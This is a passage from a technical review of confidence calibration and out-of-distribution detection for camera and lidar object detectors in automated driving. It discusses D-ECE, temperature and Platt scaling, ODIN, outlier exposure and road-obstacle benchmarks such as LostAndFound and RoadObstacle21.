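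They also require calibration to hold at each position and size. With M = 1 for a correct detection and R̂ for the box's position and size, a detector is perfectly calibrated if

P(M = 1 | P̂ = p, Ŷ = y, R̂ = r) = p for all p, y and r

Suppose a detector reports 100 objects, each with a confidence of 0.8, and half are large and half small. If 48 of the 50 large detections and 32 of the 50 small ones are correct, overall precision is 80% and calibration looks perfect. But precision is 96% for large objects and only 64% for small ones, so the detector is overconfident about small objects, which in traffic are often children or people far away.

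The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) can expose this. It has the same form as ECE, but it uses precision instead of accuracy and bins detections by position and size as well as confidence. In the example, D-ECE is 0 with a single bin and 0.16 with separate bins for large and small boxes. However, *Query2Uncertainty* and *Cal-DETR* (2023), which presents a way to train better-calibrated detectors, both compute D-ECE using only confidence bins, so the detector in the example would get a perfect score.

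Küppers and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They fitted the corrections on 70% of the images, tested them on the rest, and averaged over 20 random splits. The table gives the D-ECE in percent for the best correction of each type:

| Detector | Bins | Uncorrected | Corrected by confidence alone | Corrected by confidence and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
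| Faster R-CNN | size | 18.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| R-FCN | size | 10.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| SSD | size | 11.4 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | position | 18.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| R-FCN | position | 11.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| SSD | position | 8.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

For SSD, the ordinary correction barely reduced the errors that depend on size, even though it brought the error measured by confidence alone down to 1.3%. Position mattered less than size. Including it in the correction improved calibration by at most about half a percentage point, although Küppers and colleagues stress that calibration gets worse towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian may step into the road.

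As bins get finer, each soon has too little data. Five bins each for confidence, two coordinates, width and height make 3,125 combinations, and Küppers and colleagues ignore any with fewer than eight detections. This makes the score steadier but leaves out the rare combinations, which a safety engineer would particularly want to know about.

The book version of the survey refers readers to a later chapter that applies the method to street scenes. In it, Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation*, fitted corrections for a detector called Mask R-CNN on images from Münster and Lindau and tested them on images from Frankfurt. The detector was overconfident about pedestrians at every confidence level. Platt scaling cut its D-ECE, measured by confidence alone, from 10.8% to 3.3%. Histogram binning did almost as well, at 3.5%, but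 it merged or reordered the detections' scores, and the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well confidence separates right boxes from wrong ones, fell from 0.951 to 0.902. Platt scaling left it unchanged. (The chapter's formula weights each bin by 1/Nₘ, where Nₘ is its number of samples. This must be a slip, since it would give the emptiest bins the most influence. The 2020 paper has the correct weight.)

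The chapter extends the definition of calibration to segmentation by treating each pixel as a prediction. For networks that outline individual objects, corrections that took a pixel's position into account improved the outlines but hardly improved the probabilities.

All these definitions leave out the objects that a detector never reports. A missed cyclist has no box, and so no confidence to calibrate. A detector can therefore be perfectly calibrated even if it finds only one pedestrian in ten. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector missed 58% of objects in unfamiliar driving data, while only 13% of the boxes it reported were wrong.

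Calibration also applies to predicted quantities, such as the distance to a pedestrian. A regression model is calibrated if, for example, 95% of the true values lie at or below its predicted 95% level, and likewise for other levels. Engineers usually correct such a model by adjusting its predicted distribution to match the observed frequencies. The survey lists isotonic regression, Platt scaling, beta calibration and Gaussian processes as ways to do this. Beemelmanns and colleagues applied a similar correction to the uncertainty in the positions of three-dimensional boxes. Rescaling the variances predicted by their camera-based detector cut the average gap between expected and actual coverage from 4.4% to 1.7%.

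### When the road differs from the calibration data

Even a well-fitted correction holds only on average over the data used to fit it. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test images all come from the same distribution. When it starts to snow, the images from a car's camera may no longer come from that distribution. The correction may then be wrong in ways that vary by class, object size and image region, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection across domains. *DA-Cal* (2026) raises the same problem for semantic segmentation, where using a single temperature for all images implies that they share one distribution.

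Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean ImageNet photographs and applied them to corrupted ones. At the highest level of corruption, this raised the ECE of a network called EVA by 0.034 compared with no correction, probably because EVA was underconfident on clean images. The correction therefore raised its confidence, while corruption made it less accurate. Other networks, including an older ResNet, still benefited. Hekler and colleagues conclude that choosing the right network may matter more than correcting its output afterwards.

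The results for driving are better than this suggests. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested one detector that uses six cameras and one that uses lidar on nuScenes, a set of urban driving recordings. They fitted the corrections on clean data and then applied them to data with ten kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. They also tried a correction that depends on how closely a detected object's internal features resemble those of correctly detected training objects. The D-ECE, in percent and averaged over classes, was:

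| Detector and data | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | With feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, clean | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Camera, corrupted | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Lidar, clean | 15.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Lidar, corrupted | 22.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

In the table by Beemelmanns and colleagues, separate corrections for each class still removed 43% of the camera detector's error and 69% of the lidar detector's under corruption. Their claim that ordinary corrections become nearly useless in these conditions is roughly true for the camera detector when one correction covers all classes, which leaves its error at about 12%, but not when each class has its own. Feature similarity added little. It helped more when they fitted the camera detector and its correction in Boston and tested them in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. The similarity estimate took about 9 milliseconds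 on a data-centre chip, which is a lot for a camera that takes 30 images a second, but a simpler version took 0.6 milliseconds and did nearly as well. An ensemble of six networks was no better calibrated than the uncorrected camera detector, partly because the networks' boxes are hard to match in crowded scenes.

Better calibration does not help a detector find objects that bad weather hides. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression nearly halved a detector's calibration error in artificial fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In their own experiments, Taylor and colleagues used clear-day images to choose a confidence threshold at which a detector would miss at most 20% of objects on average. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% with the same threshold. Choosing new thresholds for night images brought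 the misses back within the limit but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A car could not brake for all of them, so this detector needs to be combined with another sensor at night, however well its confidence is calibrated.

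## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A calibrated confidence is reliable only for inputs like those used to calibrate it. In the survey by Houben and colleagues, Gannamaneni and Rottmann note that image classifiers often make high-confidence predictions on OOD inputs, citing Nguyen and colleagues (2015) and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017). This happens partly because a classifier's probabilities add up to one over a fixed list of classes, so it cannot answer "none of these". The classifier must assign a white mattress on the road to one of the listed classes, and if the mattress shares enough features with a white van, the confidence in "car" can be high.

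An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, so the threshold is often set using familiar ones. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022), a later chapter in the same book as the survey, describes a rule that flags an input if at most a share α of familiar inputs score higher. With α = 5%, about one familiar input in twenty triggers an alarm, but the rule doesn't determine how many unfamiliar inputs do.

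### What the detectors compute

The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability. A threshold of 0.3 flags every image whose highest class probability is below 0.7, but it misses the mattress if the network classifies it as a car with a confidence of 0.95.

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues published in 2018, adjusts the confidence of a trained network. It divides the logits by a temperature T, as temperature scaling does, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability:

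x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxₖ pₖ(x; T))

The score is one minus the highest probability for the altered image x̃. The alteration helps if it raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The temperature helps because, with more than two classes, it can change which of two images ranks higher. At T = 1, an image with logits of 10, 10 and 0 has a top probability of 0.50, and one with logits of 2, 1 and 1 has 0.58. At T = 10, the first image ranks higher, with 0.42 against 0.36.

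Engineers can also train a network to have low confidence on outliers. In outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues (2019), the network sees a second collection of images that contain none of the K known classes. The loss is

L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + α · E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)]

The left-hand term is the usual penalty for giving the true class y a low probability. The right-hand term is smallest when every class gets the same probability for the outlier x′. The weight α (not the share α above) sets how much the outliers count. With four classes, the right-hand penalty is 1.39 for an even split and 3.46 if one class gets 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Hein and colleagues (2019) also train for low confidence on outliers. After training, the detector applies a threshold to the confidence or the entropy as before.

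Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers in its second-to-last layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these lie from the average μₛ of the nearest class s, allowing for the spread Σₛ of that class:

a(x) = minₛ (f(x) − μₛ)ᵀ Σₛ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₛ)

With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.

Generative models provide another score. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it. If it has trained only on ordinary streets, it should rebuild the road well and a mattress lying on it badly, so a large reconstruction error flags the image as unusual. This method needs no examples of outliers, but it fails if the model is good enough at copying to rebuild the mattress too.

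Gannamaneni and Rottmann mention one method with a guarantee, from Meinke and Hein (2020), who show that a network's confidence on OOD inputs will be low under specific assumptions. The method uses Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. According to the survey, such models may work poorly on high-dimensional data and require strong assumptions about the distribution's parameters. A camera image has millions of dimensions. A guarantee for inputs far from the clusters would also not cover a picture of an ordinary street with one mattress in it, because the picture as a whole is very similar to the training images.

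Löhdefink and Rosenzweig's "observers" can use the maximum mean discrepancy to estimate how far the distribution of recent inputs or outputs is from that of the training data. This method is better suited to detecting a change that affects many inputs, such as snowfall or a move to a new city, than a single unusual object, such as a mattress.

A single network also provides signals beyond its top probability, such as entropy and gradients. A gradient score treats the network's own prediction as the true label and measures how much training on it would change the parameters, on the hypothesis that wrong predictions would require larger changes. In the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues, Tobias Riedlinger, Marius Schubert, Karsten Kahl and Rottmann tested this on the object detector YOLOv3. They fed gradient scores, statistics about overlapping candidate boxes and Monte Carlo dropout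 scores into a small classifier that predicts whether a box is correct. The AuROC, the chance that a random correct box ranks above a random wrong one, rose from 0.966 with confidence alone to 0.986 with all the scores on driving images, and from 0.830 to 0.904 on everyday photographs. Dropout was among the weakest signals on its own. All the labelled objects belonged to known classes, so the experiment shows that the scores help to find errors but not that they help to find unknown objects.

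### A few pixels in a familiar street

In image classification, the unfamiliar object usually fills the picture, but in road-obstacle tests it typically covers about 0.1% of the image. If a detector averaged its score over the whole image, an obstacle with the maximum score of 1 would raise the average by only 0.001. Detectors for segmentation therefore score each pixel, but the edges of ordinary objects cause false alarms because segmentation networks are uncertain there too.

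In 2021, Gannamaneni and Rottmann found only a few studies of OOD detection in segmentation, none designed to find whole objects, and little work on object detection. They left open whether the methods would transfer.

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues compared nine methods using segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes. They tested the methods on 1,043 images from LostAndFound and 327 from RoadObstacle21, which show objects on the road that belong to no Cityscapes class, and scored only the pixels in the road area.

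Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. The area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC) summarises precision over all levels of recall. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous ones. In percent, the results were:

| Method | LostAndFound AuPRC | LostAndFound FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AuPRC | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 |
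|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| ODIN | 52.9 | 30.0 | 11.9 | 16.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 12.9 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.8 | 35.5 | 4.9 | 50.3 |
| Extra "void" class | 4.8 | 47.0 | 10.4 | 41.5 |
| Density of features | 61.7 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 46.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 42.7 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 4.7 |
| SynBoost | 81.7 | 4.6 | 71.3 | 3.2 |
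| Entropy maximisation | 77.9 | 9.7 | 76.0 | 1.3 |

The methods from image classification transferred badly to detecting anomalous pixels. On RoadObstacle21, the highest class probability had an AuROC of 95.5% but an AuPRC of only 10%. Normal pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones, so if even a small share of them are wrongly flagged, false detections far outnumber true ones.

Feature density, which measures how common an input's features are in the training data, fell from 61.7% to 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, where the road surfaces vary more. Chan and colleagues suggest that it and some other methods may be detecting the change of surroundings rather than the obstacles. (Their printed formula for the dropout score adds two entropies where the mutual information it is meant to give is their difference. This is probably a misprint, but if the experiments used it, dropout's scores may be too low.)

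The best methods were SynBoost and entropy maximisation. SynBoost adds uncertainty scores to image resynthesis, which rebuilds the street from the predicted class map and looks for places where the result differs from the photograph. Entropy maximisation is outlier exposure applied to every pixel, with everyday photographs from COCO as the outliers. The choice of outliers matters a great deal. The "void" method also learns from outliers, but it takes them from the unlabelled parts of Cityscapes and did far worse.

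Chan and colleagues then added a small classifier to remove false detections. At a low entropy threshold of 0.3, it cut falsely flagged regions in LostAndFound from 8,068 to 290, while missed objects rose from 191 to 308. If the test set was the same 1,043 images, there was still more than one false detection for every four images.

Scores have risen since *Fishyscapes* (2019) introduced a benchmark that combines street scenes containing pasted-in objects with photographs of real road hazards. Its abstract concluded that anomaly detection was "far from solved even for ordinary situations". *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AuPRC of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the general anomaly test of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark that also includes RoadObstacle21. On the real hazards in Fishyscapes, it reports an AuPRC of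 75.0%, the best of the methods compared. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 69.5% on the validation images for those hazards, compared with 46.0% for Mask2Anomaly, the system from *Unmasking Anomalies* (2023).

Both 2026 methods use models that link images with text. The method with the 75.0% result uses prompts for OOD objects, and if these name likely hazards, part of the gain comes from roughly describing the objects in advance. For models trained on web images, the training data may also include many of the objects that count as unknown in these tests.

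### Rare objects and frequent alarms

Benchmark images usually contain an obstacle, whereas most frames on a real drive do not. Suppose one frame in 10,000 holds an unknown object, and a detector flags 95% of those frames and 5% of normal ones. In 10,000 frames, it raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 499.95) ≈ 0.2%

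At 30 frames a second, that is about 1.5 false alarms each second. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one normal frame in 10,500, or about one every six minutes. Chan and colleagues mention a stricter rule that compares each score with the highest one expected over a long series of images. This reduces false alarms from repeated testing, but an object then needs a higher score to be flagged.

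Tracking over time could help more. Sämann's part of the survey describes ways to carry information from one frame to the next, mainly to improve segmentation and save computation, and the same idea can filter out false alarms. If the car reacted only after five flagged frames in a row and the errors were independent, the 1.5 false alarms a second would drop to about one every 30 hours. This would delay the reaction by a sixth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres.

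But errors in successive frames are correlated. A wet patch that looks strange in one frame will probably look strange in the next. If each false alarm lasts two seconds, the same 5% of frames produce one continuous alarm about every 40 seconds, and a five-frame rule removes almost none of these alarms.

Another filter is to ignore objects that don't affect the car's path, such as a strange object on a balcony. Chan and colleagues score only the road area, which removes false alarms from buildings and sky. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* also filters detections by location. On the road-obstacle test, its AuPRC was 4.7 points higher and its FPR95 2.4 points lower than those of Maskomaly, a similar method that also needs no extra training. The gain on small obstacles is encouraging, although the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's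 effect. A fixed road area leaves out an animal at the kerb that is about to cross. If a network draws the road boundary, it may exclude the unknown object along with the pavement.

### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores and thresholds will not solve the underlying problem. A classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between known classes, and feature distance measures how unusual the network's internal description of an image is. Neither is the probability that the image comes from a different distribution. The BMW X7 that people label as both a car and a van can produce high uncertainty even if the training data contain many of them, while the mattress can produce almost none.

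In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AuROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The researchers also compared 14 models trained on ImageNet. Uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images on average.

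Their argument also applies to Bayesian methods and ensembles. A proper posterior narrows as data accumulate, so with unlimited familiar data, model uncertainty would vanish for every input, including unfamiliar objects. When Li and colleagues gave a Bayesian last layer more training data, it got worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

Modelling the training distribution directly does not fix this either. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. A detector that uses the true density of familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AuROC of about 0.86. One that simply flags high values reaches 0.92, because that is where the unfamiliar inputs are. Finding the better rule requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar distribution. What matters is the ratio

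p(x | OOD) / p(x)

Chan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2022. They show that re-encoding the data can move any anomaly into the middle of the distribution but doesn't change a ratio to a reference distribution of anomalies. They use COCO photographs to try to supply that reference.

The objection therefore does not rule out useful detection where engineers can describe the unknown well enough. "Any solid object on the road surface" is a much narrower category than "anything absent from the training data", and the results for entropy maximisation suggest that COCO is a fair stand-in for it. Li and colleagues doubt that such stand-ins work in general, and mention autonomous driving as a field where the unknown differs each time. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unknown" class. The network then recognised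 bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

Outlier exposure may also make a model worse at recognising known classes under changed conditions. In their test on small photographs, it reduced accuracy on such images by more than 10%. Chan and colleagues report a loss of at most 0.3% on the original segmentation task, but they measured it on Cityscapes, which has no scenes in snow or at night. A car should recognise a pedestrian in snow, not just flag the snow as unfamiliar, so this trade-off needs testing on the road.

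Work from 2026 supports parts of the objection and also shows that errors in the tests can distort results. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AuROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, to a class that was labelled OOD although the network had trained on it. Removing that class from training raised the figure to 0.911. Even in tests without this error, no detector that lacked labelled OOD examples matched a classifier that had seen them, which reached 0.87 to 1.00. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks and 21 detection methods and found that OOD detection first improved and then declined as classification accuracy rose.

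The evidence on generative models as OOD detectors is mixed. Li and colleagues found that the training loss of a modern diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, could fail badly as an OOD score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites other work in which denoising models are particularly effective detectors. It also cites proofs that no method can learn OOD detection in general without assumptions about the distributions.

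Even a perfect OOD detector could not determine whether a car's network was wrong. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes tests on radar images in which the detector marked most of one data set as outliers, although the classifier's accuracy on that set stayed high. A car that treated every outlier as a failure would keep slowing down for objects that its network had recognised correctly.
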